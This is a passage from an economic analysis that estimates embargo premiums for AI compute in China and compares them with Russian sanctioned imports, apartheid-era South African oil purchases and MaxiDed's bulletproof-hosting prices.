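Only the one-year row resembles the American market in August 2026. Akash's median on-demand price for a B300 that month was $7.98 per GPU-hour, while longer contracts cost around $4. BTW Media reports that the cloud company Sharon AI signed a five-year, $373 million contract whose first batch is 2,048 B300s. If that batch is the whole contract, the price is $4.16 per GPU-hour. BTW Media also reports that QumulusAI, another cloud company, had earlier sold three-year subscriptions worth more than $124 million on a cluster of 1,280 GPUs, which is about $3.69 per GPU-hour.

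A one-year contract makes little commercial sense, however. At the early-August forward price of 9.06 million yuan per server, 32 servers would have cost about 290 million yuan to buy, roughly 142 million less than the 432 million Moonshot would have paid to rent them for a year. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions, and these companies would presumably pay something to keep it off their books. But it's hard to believe they would pay that much and give the servers back at the end.

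Another contract for the same number of machines also suggests a longer term. In July 2026 Xingyun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, agreed to rent 32 "high-end" GPU servers from a state-owned supplier for 299.57 million yuan including tax, according to its *Announcement on Signing Major Contract and Framework Agreement*. The price covers five years, after which the two sides share profits for another three.

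299.57m yuan ÷ (32 servers × 60 months) ≈ 156,000 yuan per server per month

156,000 yuan ÷ 6.8 ÷ 5,840 ≈ $3.93 per GPU-hour

The filing doesn't name the chip, and the hourly figure assumes eight per server. Xingyun may pay less than the stated price, because it can deduct from the rent any government computing subsidies its supplier obtains. The Moonshot contract is worth 44% more per server than Xingyun's. That amount per server would have covered almost six years' rent on a B300 server at April's top rate of 190,000 yuan a month.

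Bloomberg may have calculated the 350% by comparing the value of the contract with the price of buying the machines. The implied American price is $450,000 per server, which is about what a B300 server costs to buy in the United States. If it did, the 350% is not a rental premium and can't be used to infer the contract's length.

If the documents are accurate, Moonshot's contract seems most likely to run three to five years, which means it agreed to pay between $5.78 and $9.63 per GPU-hour. The five-year price is 39% more than Sharon AI's customer pays. The three-year price is 2.6 times QumulusAI's, but that comparison exaggerates the premium because QumulusAI sold its subscriptions earlier, probably before much of the 2026 rise in rents. The estimated rental premium therefore ranges from about 40% to about 160%, and it rests on a single disputed contract.

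### Renting abroad

The clearest price for renting abroad, the lawful alternative until November 2026, comes from Datasection, a Japanese data centre operator. According to MEXC, Datasection agreed in July 2025 to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million for a site in Osaka, backed by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million.

$406m ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) ≈ $3.09 per GPU-hour

Datasection has not named its main customer, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, that it was the Chinese technology group Tencent. The newspaper valued Datasection's contracts with that customer at more than $1.2 billion, for much of a stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. If the contracts covered all 15,000 for three years, the price would be $3.04 per chip-hour, so the two figures agree reasonably well.

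A price of $3.09 per GPU-hour leaves little room for a premium. The chips alone cost Datasection $2.07 per GPU-hour over the three years. If servers are 71% of a cluster's lifetime cost, as IFP estimates, and the $272 million covered only servers, the full cost was about $2.92. That leaves 17 cents, plus whatever the chips are worth when the contract ends. Datasection was earning roughly an ordinary margin on a customer that could not lawfully have bought the same chips at home.

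This explains much of why rents inside China are low. A company that could rent a B300 in Osaka or Malaysia at about the world price had no reason to pay much more in Qingyang, unless it needed the machine nearby or wanted to keep its data in the country. Estimates of what a haven could charge have to allow for this, because a treaty that left one lawful place to train would hold down prices everywhere else.

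### After the remote-access rule

The rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies abroad, removed much of that alternative. It is a rough natural experiment because it cut off one group of customers without moving the chips. If those customers had been keeping rents up, rents should fall outside China and rise inside it.

Early signs suggest that the US rule reduced demand abroad. Liquid Compute's B300 index fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. At its average growth rate over the previous 11 months, it would have reached about $8.00, so it ended about 10% below trend. According to Stan, Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asian operators who had been selling to Chinese companies had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. At around the same time, a reseller reported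 that rents inside China were rising. The most direct evidence is a report in The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, that Moonshot scrapped a deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week the US announced the rule.

But the index may have started falling before the rule existed. The two readings are almost four weeks apart, and the rule had been in force for only five days when the second was taken. Nvidia's limit on how much capacity its partners could rent to Chinese customers, which Downing reported on 9 November, could also have lowered the index. Jain also has a commercial interest in the story, because an exchange earns money when capacity needs a new buyer.

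Prices for other chips don't fit a general glut. In the week to 28 November, the price of the B300 fell by 5.7% on the index that EconoTimes reports, but the B200 rose by 4.7%, the H100 by 2.1% and the H200 by 14.7%. Datasection's stock included B200s, so capacity that Chinese customers gave up should have pushed down B200 prices too. EconoTimes suggests that traders may expect more B300s to arrive. But supply-chain sources cited by the Taiwanese newspaper China Times said new orders were still taking 26 to 40 weeks, so a sudden increase in supply was unlikely.

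The indices also differ on the level of prices by far more than the drop they are supposed to measure. EconoTimes gives $10.85 for a B300 in late November, 51% above Liquid Compute's figure from four days earlier. The indices use different methods and cover different contracts. SemiAnalysis, for instance, surveys operators and buyers on terms that run from on-demand use to five years, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*. A premium calculated from Chinese and American rents measured on different bases can be off by half even if the law has no effect on prices.

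The test of the rule is also not over, because many existing contracts can run until the February deadline. If the rule caused the 53-cent fall, that figure probably understates the eventual effect abroad. The price rise inside China matters more for a haven, because it would show what excluded customers pay once they have lost the lawful alternative, but no index measures it yet.

### From the price of a server to the price of an hour

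Until better rental data appear, server prices can give a rough idea of where Chinese rents are heading. An operator who buys a server has to recover its price from the hours it sells:

hourly capital cost = server price ÷ (8 × hours in service × utilisation)

The eight is the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of hours that a customer pays for, so a server that stands idle one hour in five has a utilisation of 80%. Four years contain 35,040 hours. For a $1 million server in constant use:

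$1,000,000 ÷ (8 × 35,040 × 1) = $3.57 per GPU-hour

| Server price | Hourly capital cost at 100% utilisation | At 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | $1.96 | $2.45 |
| $1,000,000 | $3.57 | $4.46 |
| $3,000,000 | $10.70 | $13.38 |

The formula leaves out networking and electricity. Based on IFP's cost shares, these add about $0.80 per GPU-hour for a $550,000 server, and smuggling the server doesn't raise them. They bring a permitted operator's full cost to about $2.76 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能* uses $2.26 for a cloud company that owns its B300s, which would correspond to a server price of about $450,000. The formula is therefore roughly right for the compliant market.

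With the same $0.80 added, the operator of a $1 million server must charge about $4.37 to break even over four years, and the operator of a $3 million server about $11.50. In April, when a server cost about $1 million, the highest rent Reuters reported was $4.78, so someone who bought at that price and rented the machine out was making very little.

In the $3 million case, the server costs 5.5 times the American price, but a rent of $11.50 is only 60% above Liquid Compute's late-November price and 6% above the one EconoTimes reports. These premiums look small because chips were scarce everywhere, which had raised American rents to between two and a half and four times an operator's cost. If chips were plentiful in the compliant market and rents there fell to $2.76, a rent of $11.50 would be more than 300% higher.

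### Why the two premiums diverge

Rents lag behind server prices partly because of the chips already in the country. Most of the smuggled stock arrived when the hardware premium was 50% or less. An operator who paid 4 million yuan for a B300 server in late 2025 has a capital cost of about $2.10 per GPU-hour, and can make money at rents that would lose money for someone who bought in December 2026. Earlier buyers don't have to charge less, but new buyers cannot pass on what they paid as long as earlier buyers compete with one another for tenants, as they also did until recently with data centres abroad.

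Resale value has been even more important. A server worth 7 million yuan in April was quoted at 22 million by early December. At the top April rate, its owner would have collected about 1.3 million yuan in rent over those seven months, and would have gained 15 million on the machine if a buyer would pay the quoted price. Owners who expect that kind of gain can accept almost any rent. But if Beijing let in H200s or Huawei's output grew quickly, a $3 million server could lose most of its value within months, and an operator who fears this will want to recover the purchase price in much less than four years.

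A buyer who expects to resell a server can subtract the expected resale price from the purchase price before dividing by GPU-hours. A $3 million server that loses half its value in two years costs $10.70 per GPU-hour, the same as one that loses all its value in four.

The risk of seizure pushes rents up instead of down. If the authorities take one server in five at the end of each year, a server serves on average 2.95 years out of a possible four:

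1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 2.95 years

That raises the capital cost of a $3 million server from $10.70 to $14.50 per GPU-hour. The tenant avoids both this loss and having banned hardware in its accounts, so it should be willing to pay more per hour than the server's price alone implies. The low rents of 2024 and early 2026 suggest that Chinese operators didn't think the risk was large. American law punishes the people who export the chips, and Nvidia's refusal to repair them probably worried an operator in Qingyang more than the police did.

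Contract length may matter most for a haven. Server prices reflect what buyers expect to earn over several years, while a one-year rent reflects only how scarce chips are now, so buyers who expect scarcity to get worse will bid up servers before rents move. A developer with one large model to train may also want a cluster for only a few months. Suppose an operator pays $3 million for a server and has a customer lined up for only one year. It has to recover $42.81 per GPU-hour if the server will then be worthless, or $21.40 if it can resell the server for half the price. With steady customers for four years, it would have to recover $10.70 per GPU-hour.

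## What have embargoed countries paid for other goods?

Outside the chip trade, embargoed countries have paid premiums ranging from about 2%, for Egyptian oil sold to South Africa in the late 1980s, to about 300%, for Chinese machine tools sold to Russia in 2025. Much of the difference seems to come from how many sellers were still willing to deal with the buyer. These premiums are better documented than chip prices, because customs offices log every declared shipment and investigators have published some of the contracts. But these records have faults too, and two reasonable calculations from the same Russian data give premiums of 300% and less than 50%.

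### What Chinese suppliers charge Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia. Their common high-priority list covers 50 types of goods that Russian weapons contain or arms factories need, from processors and ball bearings to computer-controlled machine tools. China supplied 25–30% of Russia's imports of these goods before the war and now supplies about 75–85%.

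The most recent price comparison is *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics. It uses exports reported by Russia's trading partners because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. For each type of good and each month, Risinger and Hilgenstock divided the value of the trade by the number of items to get an average price. They capped extreme prices so that a few misreported shipments would not dominate, then compared what Russia paid with what other buyers paid.

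In 2025 Russia paid Chinese exporters about four times what their other customers paid for these goods, a premium of about 300%. It had already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because its factories ordered better versions or smaller quantities. The premium doubled in 2023, when Chinese exports of the goods to Russia rose sharply, and kept rising as Russia grew more dependent on China.

Russia's premium over the world price, however, was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined. This calculation compares the prices Russia pays all its suppliers with prices in all other trade, including expensive Western goods. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose European factories sell a component for $100 and Chinese factories sell it for $20, and the world buys equal numbers of each, so the average price is $60. If Russia pays a Chinese factory $80, it pays four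 times the usual Chinese price but only a third more than the world average.

- compared with China's other customers: $80 ÷ $20 = 4.00, a premium of 300%
- compared with the world average: $80 ÷ $60 ≈ 1.33, a premium of 33%

If Russia receives the ordinary $20 component, the 33% figure leaves out most of what it is overpaying. If it receives a better one that China sells elsewhere for $50, the true premium is 60%, and most of the 300% reflects the better quality.

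*From Sanctions to Price Surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), by two economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), compared how prices changed after the invasion for sanctioned and other goods, and for exports to Russia and elsewhere. Comparing price increases instead of price levels removes differences that existed before the war. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024 and by 9% for other countries, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

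1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72

Russia's price therefore rose by about 72% relative to everyone else's. If Russia was paying four times the ordinary Chinese price by 2025, it would have been paying about 2.3 times that price before the invasion (4 ÷ 1.72). The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different years and goods, but it fits the finding that the premium doubled. It also means that war and sanctions probably raised Russia's price by closer to 70% than 300%.

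Other comparisons give somewhat lower figures. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose 40–60% more than those of other products, while prices of sanctioned goods from Central Asia doubled. RBC-Ukraine puts the rise for Türkiye at 25–55% and reports that the cost of ball bearings from China rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%. If the 76% refers to the total bill, each bearing cost about twice as much as before (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

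### The parts of a premium

An embargo premium can cover longer or riskier transport, middlemen's fees, the cost of getting payments through, compensation for legal risk, and the extra profit a seller can take once competitors have left. This matters for an AI haven because only the extra profit is certain to be economic rent.

The best data for separating transport from the rest come from the French research institute CEPII. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) used a database that still includes Russian import declarations, up to June 2024. They estimated how much the price of each product from each exporting country rose for Russia relative to other destinations. The average rise was 13%. It was 22% for goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, and 122% for those countries' exports of strategic goods (those on the high-priority list).

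An exporter's declaration leaves out freight and insurance, and the importer's declaration includes them. The gap between the two therefore measures the cost of getting the goods to Russia. For strategic goods from countries without sanctions, exporters' declared prices rose by about 45%, and the ratio of import price to export price rose by 53%:

1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22

Slightly more than half of the increase therefore arose after the goods left the exporter. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute this to transport and insurance, but those costs alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. If freight and insurance originally added 5% to the price of a component, they would now have to add about 61% (1.05 × 1.53 ≈ 1.61), yet small electronic parts cost little to ship relative to their value. The gap probably also includes fees to companies that resold the goods on the way, and some exporters may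 have declared less than they were paid. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 26% to 87%.

For Russian imports as a whole, by contrast, transport and insurance added only 3%, while exporters' prices rose by 9%. Emlinger and Lefebvre conclude that most of the increase was extra profit for exporters. The switch to new suppliers doesn't explain it, because they were generally cheaper than the Western firms they replaced. Re-export fees don't explain it either, because prices rose by about 5% for goods that intermediary countries imported from the West and sent on to Russia, compared with about 27% for other goods. That evidence is much weaker for strategic goods. Prices of re-exported strategic goods rose by an estimated 58%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true increase could have been close to zero.

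Economic theory suggests why the loss of competitors can matter more than the other parts. The model in Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026), in *Trading around Geopolitics*, a study of Turkish exports to Russia, gives a seller's price as:

price = payment risk factor × cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε is the percentage by which the seller's sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. It depends on the seller's market share, S:

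ε = ρ − S × (ρ − η)

The symbol ρ stands for how readily buyers switch between sellers of the same good, and η for how readily they switch to a different kind of good. If ρ is 5 and η is 1.5, which are illustrative values, a seller's price changes with its market share as follows:

| Seller's market share | ε | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.65 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1.44 |
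| 100% | 1.50 | 3.00 |

A seller that goes from a tenth of the market to half raises its price by only 13%, but if it gets the whole market, it raises its price by 135%. Even a few competitors therefore keep the premium fairly small.

Payment risk adds less to the price. If there is a 10% chance that the buyer will pay only half the bill, the seller expects to collect 95% of it and raises its price by about 5%. Sellers can also avoid the risk by demanding payment in advance. Among Turkish firms that exported to Russia both before and after the invasion, the share of sales paid for in advance rose by 6.4 percentage points. Many also began to invoice in lira instead of dollars, because sanctions had made dollar payments more expensive to process. A buyer who pays in advance finances the deal and takes the risk that the goods never arrive, and the recorded price includes neither cost.

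The same study gives a rare estimate of the cost of legal risk. Türkiye imposed no sanctions, so its firms could lawfully sell to Russia, but some had Western owners. Exports to Russia from American-owned firms fell by about 72%, while firms without Western owners increased theirs by about a third. The American-owned firms also cut sales of goods that no sanctions covered, so they cut back further than the law required. Corsetti and colleagues calculate that for firms with Western owners, the fear of penalties and bad publicity had the same effect as a tariff of up to 42%.

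A firm exposed to Western pressure might need to earn roughly that much more before it would sell as freely as its competitors. Most Turkish firms had no such exposure, so Russian buyers could go to them without paying the extra. An operator that rents out accelerators has more to lose, because it could be cut off from new ones.

### Why customs prices can mislead

Nearly all of the Russian estimates use unit values, the total value of a trade divided by the number of items or kilograms. A unit value averages everything in a customs category, so it changes when buyers switch to a different product, even if no seller changes its price.

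Switching to cheaper goods can hide a premium completely. In 2021, Russian imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost 78% more on average than the same types of goods from other countries. Suppose a factory that used to buy German bearings for $178 each now pays $150 each for Chinese ones that usually cost $100. It pays a 50% premium, but the unit value of its bearing imports falls by 16%.

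Emlinger and Lefebvre show the size of this effect by calculating a price index in two ways. When they kept Russia's mix of suppliers and products as it was before the war, import prices rose by more than 50% during 2022, then settled about 20% above their level at the end of 2021. When they used what Russia actually bought, the jump in the second quarter of 2022 was only 15.7%. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) also concludes that Russia has moved to lower-quality suppliers of high-priority goods. Simola cites survey data in which Russian firms often rate the substitutes as worse.

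The error can go the other way if sellers send Russia better versions than they send elsewhere. Serbia's exports show how hard this is to check. In 2021, less than 30% of its exports to Russia were "high-range", meaning their unit value was at least 15% above the world median for the product. By 2023 the share had nearly doubled. Russia may have been buying better goods or paying a large markup on ordinary ones, and the definition counts both as high-range.

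The Turkish study can separate the two because it has data on individual firms. It compares each firm's sales of the same product to Russia and to other countries, before and after the invasion. The value of exports to Russia rose by 33% and the quantity by 28%, which implies a price rise of less than 4%. For sanctioned goods alone, the price rose by about 5%, while BOFIT found a rise of 25% to 55% in average Turkish prices.

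Much of the rise in Turkish unit values therefore seems to come from a change in who was selling and what they sold. More than 8,000 Turkish firms began exporting to Russia after the invasion. But 5% is probably too low for the premium as a whole, because the comparison can't include the prices of firms that had never sold to Russia, and it leaves out re-exported Western goods, where middlemen may have charged the most.

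An exporter can also falsely declare a banned item under the customs code of an unrestricted one, which removes the sale from the statistics on sanctioned goods and raises the average price recorded under that code. Goods declared for one country may end up in another. Chupilkin and Javorcik found that about half of the unusual growth in European and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022–23 consisted of goods that were supposed to travel through Russia and never reached the declared country. Customs records contain the price the European exporter declared, and nobody outside the deal knows what the Russian buyer paid.

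The data are weakest for the goods most like AI chips. In Risinger and Hilgenstock's figures, China's premium is smallest for integrated circuits and for a group that includes wireless and navigation equipment. But for processors and several other types of chip, Hong Kong replaced the lost Western supply, and it has published only partial figures. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Western chips still reach Russia through the city. A single customs code also covers processors and controllers of every price. A small premium on Chinese exports of chips to Russia is therefore weak evidence of what a Russian buyer pays for a restricted American one.

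Researchers disagree even about quantities. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that suppliers in countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost volume for 73% of strategic products. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the total value of Russia's high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period. The findings differ in part because the 73% figure counts small product categories the same as large ones, and because the two studies used declarations from different countries.

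### South Africa's oil under apartheid

South Africa's oil purchases are a useful contrast because some of the contracts are public. Arab and other oil-exporting countries stopped selling to the apartheid government in 1973, but Iran kept supplying about 95% of South Africa's oil until the Shah fell in 1979. A state body, the Strategic Fuel Fund, then secretly bought oil for most of the country's oil companies.

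In the late 1970s South Africa at times paid 70% above the world price for oil, and by 1990 it was paying middlemen about 20%, according to Mills. His article on the country's attempts to produce its own fuel, *The Mossgas Legacy*, gives no source for either figure. In a 1980 deal, the broker Marino Chiavelli received $7.5 million a month on 120,000 barrels a day of Saudi oil, according to Koch (1995). That works out to about $2 a barrel. Koch's article, *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions*, draws on a book by the Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch group that monitored the embargo.

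$7,500,000 ÷ (120,000 × 30) ≈ $2.08 a barrel

That was roughly 7% of the price of crude, which then sold for about $30 a barrel. Others in the chain may also have taken a share.

Later contracts were much cheaper. South Africa's Public Protector, an official who investigates government misconduct, published the terms in *The Purchase of Egyptian Crude Oil and the Related Payments to Interstate*. In June 1988 the Strategic Fuel Fund agreed to buy 20,000 barrels a day of Egyptian oil through a trading company called Interstate. It paid Egypt's official price plus a margin of 30 cents a barrel and an administration fee of 5 to 10 cents. In the last of these contracts, signed in May 1991, the margin and fee totaled 35 cents. Crude cost about $18 a barrel in 1990, so the premium was about 2%. The premium over the market price may have been even smaller, since Egyptian crude was worth more than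 its official price.

When sanctions eased in 1992, the fund signed a contract directly with Egypt's state oil company. The payment to Interstate fell to 6 cents a barrel, most of it compensation for giving up its own supply contract. The oil and the producer were the same, so the 29-cent drop is a fairly good measure of what the embargo had been worth to the middleman.

The 2% and 20% figures cannot both be typical. The contracts are better evidence for the oil they cover, but they involve only one supplier, whose prices the fund considered competitive. Other suppliers could have charged more. ODI, a British development think tank, describes South Africa's trade statistics from the sanctions years as far from comprehensive, and laws on strategic supplies kept oil companies from revealing where their crude came from.

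According to the Public Protector, the margins covered the trader's costs and the political and commercial risks of breaking sanctions. But in 1989 a South African minister had the fund sign a contract in which a large part of the margin went to the election campaign of a politician in Ivory Coast. In 1984 the leader of the opposition had alleged that the fund paid suppliers 310 million rand more than it had agreed to. Prime Minister P. W. Botha said that an investigation had found no corruption, as The Press' *S.A. oil buyers spent too much—Opposition* (1984) reports.

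Secrecy made overpayment hard to detect, and the buyers were not spending their own money. According to Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid*, the South African state covered the premiums on imported oil and recovered them from motorists through a fuel levy. A government that secretly rented training capacity abroad could have the same weak incentive to bargain, whereas a private developer would want to know where its money went.

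South Africa also lost money to fraud, which price premiums don't include. The fund bought a cargo of stolen oil carried by the tanker *Salem*, which was then deliberately sunk for the insurance. The country lost $30.5 million, according to TIME's *South Africa*. Embargoed buyers are attractive targets for fraud because they can't easily complain in public about purchases they weren't supposed to make. The Shenzhen buyers who waited for B300 servers that never came had the same problem.

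The premium on imported oil was only part of what the embargo cost. The Shipping Research Bureau's estimate, which Mills cites, also included the oil stockpiles, the search for domestic oil and the plants that made fuel from coal, and the total was almost as much as the cost of the crude itself. Making fuel from coal cost the state-backed company Sasol about $23 a barrel when crude cost $18, so the government was willing to pay at least 28% more for some of its fuel to have a supply nobody could cut off. A barrel of embargoed Egyptian crude cost it only 2% extra. An excluded buyer can pay far less than it is willing to when several sellers compete for its business.

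### Enforcement, routes and time

Stricter enforcement doesn't always raise the price. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium, but EconPol reports that payment difficulties with third countries reduced Russian imports. Both can be true if a blocked payment prevents a purchase at any price. Customs data don't include purchases that never happened, so the average price can stay flat while supply falls.

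Enforcement against smuggled chips seems to have raised prices more than American pressure on China's sales to Russia did, because the chip controls apply to the good itself. Most of what China sells Russia is made in China and is legal for the seller to export, so American pressure could cut off less of the supply.

The number of available routes matters at least as much. The Los Angeles Times' *Breaches of S. Africa Oil Ban Rise* (1988) reports that a United Nations panel recorded 64 reported breaches of the oil embargo on South Africa in 1988, twice as many as the year before, and blamed a global oil glut and plenty of available ships. The contract with the 35-to-40-cent premium was from the same year. Around 1980, when the revolution in Iran had made oil scarce worldwide, margins had been so high that the government took over most of the buying. The inflation-adjusted price of a barrel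 in rand fell by 65% between 1980 and 1990, and producers with oil to spare had more reason to sell to an embargoed buyer.

Closing one route has a limited effect while others remain open. In early 2023 the European Union and the United Kingdom restricted shipments of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, through Russia to its neighbours. Chupilkin and Javorcik find that the trade that went missing on the way then fell somewhat for these goods relative to others, but do not report that it ended.

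An embargoed buyer's premium shrinks over time if it gains suppliers, but may rise every year if it comes to depend on one. South Africa's oil premium fell over a decade as it found more suppliers and built its own plants to make oil from coal. Coal supplied 120,000 of the 330,000 barrels a day it needed as the embargo weakened, or 36%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grip of Oil Embargo on South Africa Loosens*. Russia's premium on Chinese goods rose for years because it depended more heavily on China each year.

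### Which goods are most like AI chips

The goods differ most in how many sellers the buyer could turn to and how easily the buyer could do without the good. The table adds the B300 server for comparison, using its US price of $550,000.

| Good and buyer | Premium | Sellers left to the buyer | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian crude oil, South Africa, 1988–91 | about 2% | many producers and traders | other crude, fuel from coal |
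| Sanctioned goods from Türkiye, Russia | price rise of about 5% (same firm and product) or 25–55% (all sellers) | thousands of Turkish firms, plus other countries | usually Chinese versions |
| Controlled goods from China, Russia, 2021–24 | rise of about 72% relative to other countries | many Chinese makers, some re-exporters | often lower-quality versions |
| Machine tools from China, Russia, 2025 | about 300% | mostly Chinese makers | few |
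| B300 server, China, December 2026 | about 490% | resellers of one company's product | older Nvidia chips, some Huawei |

Oil is the weakest comparison because dozens of countries produce it, a refinery can use crude from several of them, and any trader with a tanker can supply it. Accelerators come mainly from Nvidia, and switching to a competitor's chips is much harder than switching crude. An embargoed country also needs oil every day, whereas a developer may need a very large cluster for a few months.

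Machine tools are a closer comparison. Western and Japanese companies made the best ones, and once they left, Russia had few alternatives to China. Russia also bought too little to influence the price. Before the war it paid only a modest premium for Chinese machines, so most of the 300% premium appeared after its other suppliers left. Machine tools are also the only group on the high-priority list for which Russia has increased its imports, so its arms industry was willing to buy more even at several times the normal price.

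A Chinese machine-tool maker sells to Russia lawfully under Chinese rules, as an AI haven would sell computing time to a developer shut out by a treaty. But the Chinese company makes its own machines, whereas a haven would have to obtain accelerators from a supplier subject to American law. The Chinese company can raise its price without its costs rising, so it would keep more of a 300% premium as profit than a haven would.

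## What do customers pay hosts that promise to ignore the law?

MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host that closed in 2018, typically charged 40% to 54% more for a server where customers could break the rules than for a similar one where they couldn't. It still made very little money. HavenCo, which in 2000 offered to host data beyond the reach of other countries' laws, attracted about ten customers. Both companies rented out ordinary servers that were available in many other places, so scarcity raised their prices far less than it raises the price of a smuggled chip.

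### MaxiDed's prices

Dutch and Thai police closed the hosting company MaxiDed in May 2018, arrested two men and seized its servers. The seized records go back to January 2011 and are unusually complete for an illegal market. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used them in *Platforms in Everything* to reconstruct the company's sales and costs. They checked the records against a police wiretap, archived copies of the company's web shop and data from a payment firm, and found few inconsistencies.

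MaxiDed, registered in Dominica, had no network of its own. Outside merchants listed servers they could rent from ordinary hosting companies. MaxiDed sold the servers under its own name and kept 20% of each sale. Every listing showed which kinds of abuse, if any, the customer could commit, and about a quarter of the 56,113 listings allowed some.

The median price of a physical server was $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without. For a virtual server, which is a share of a physical machine, the medians were $35 and $25.

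- physical server: $146 ÷ $95 ≈ 1.54, a premium of 54%
- virtual server: $35 ÷ $25 = 1.40, a premium of 40%

The premium was much higher for the activities most likely to bring complaints. The table classifies each listing by the riskiest activity it allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Multiple of the ordinary price | Median lease | Leases that complaints cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
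| None | $50 | 1.0 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 1.3 | 92 days | 18% |
| Servers for hiding traffic or downloading shared files | $55 | 1.1 | 90 days | 23% |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright complaints | $108 | 2.2 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 3.3 | 46 days | 15% |
| Faking the source of traffic, typically to flood a target | $174 | 3.5 | 31 days | 19% |

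The multiple of 3.5 probably overstates the premium. The $50 median for ordinary listings lies between the medians for virtual and physical servers, so the figures evidently mix the two. If all the riskiest listings were for physical servers, their premium over ordinary physical servers would be about 83% ($174 ÷ $95). The medians are also based on asking prices, and about 80% of the listings that allowed abuse never sold. If cheaper listings sold best, customers paid less than the medians suggest.

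Prices rose as fewer sellers would take the risk. Over the years, 12,344 listings allowed file sharing, but only 396 allowed customers to fake the source of their traffic. A single merchant sold most of the servers for the riskier activities. Russian buyers of Chinese machine tools faced a similar loss of choice but paid a far higher premium.

The premium bought tolerance but little protection. Customers paid in advance, and got no refund if the hosting company that owned the server shut it down. When complaints led to the suspension of one customer's server, MaxiDed asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on, about twice the median monthly rent for such a machine. Customers limited their losses by taking shorter leases for riskier work. In the riskiest category, complaints ended 19% of leases early, and the median customer affected lost 6 days of a lease that typically ran for 31:

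19% × (6 ÷ 31) ≈ 4% of the rent

The same calculation for servers that hid traffic or downloaded shared files gives about 7%. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, but it shows that a takedown cost these customers little. They expected to lose servers and could replace them quickly.

### Why the markup left so little profit

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in a little over seven years from 6,782 paying customers, or about $500 each. It paid $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies, which left about $280,000, or 8% of revenue, to cover staff, offices and equipment. Its profit was less than that and may have been negative.

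Part of the reason is that DepFile, a file-sharing business that belonged to MaxiDed's owners, left about $400,000 in server bills unpaid. Even if DepFile had paid, MaxiDed would have made only about $680,000 in total, less than $100,000 a year.

The median prices show how thinly a markup spreads. Suppose a merchant rents a physical server for $95, the median price without abuse, and sells it through MaxiDed for $146:

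- MaxiDed's fee: 20% × $146 = $29.20 a month
- left for the merchant: $146 − $95 − $29.20 = $21.80 a month

These sums had to cover MaxiDed's work of finding customers and processing their payments, and the merchant's work of answering their messages and finding a new supplier when a hosting company refused to keep serving them. If an employee costs $3,000 a month, MaxiDed's fees on 103 such servers would pay for one. At its peak the company had 1,620 active servers of all kinds, many of them cheaper than these.

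Competition kept the markup from growing. A merchant needed almost no capital because it could copy offers from a hosting company's website and pay for a server only after a customer had paid. Fourteen outside merchants tried reselling this way, and two supplied 89% of the listings that allowed abuse. Most of the others earned almost nothing.

Suppliers were also easy to replace. MaxiDed's servers came from 394 hosting companies, and although 15 of them supplied half the servers that allowed abuse, merchants could turn to hundreds of others. This kept the service running, but it gave MaxiDed and its merchants no advantage that a rival couldn't copy.

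The company's profit fell as its revenue grew. The records show a profit of about $278,000 on revenue of $458,000 in 2013, and $7,000 on a record $733,000 in 2016. In 2017 it lost $306,000. The early profits may be overstated, since the accounts for 2011 contain almost no costs, but the later decline fits Noroozian and colleagues' view that competition between merchants cut everyone's margins.

DepFile, by contrast, made a profit of $4.4 million on revenue of $12.9 million between 2013 and 2018, partly by distributing child sexual abuse material. The owners earned almost 16 times as much from using servers themselves as from renting them out.

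Other criminal businesses could also have paid their hosts much more than they did. *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018), a study of networks of hijacked computers, estimated what four such businesses spent on hosting and on spreading their malicious software. In spam, bank fraud and click fraud, the two together took at most 1.1% of revenue. In attacks that flood websites with traffic, they took about 25%. These estimates come from models, not from the businesses' accounts. But if they are roughly right, a spammer could have paid ten times as much for hosting and still spent no more than 11% of revenue on it, and the price stayed low only because many other hosts were available.

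### Sanctions and takedowns since 2025

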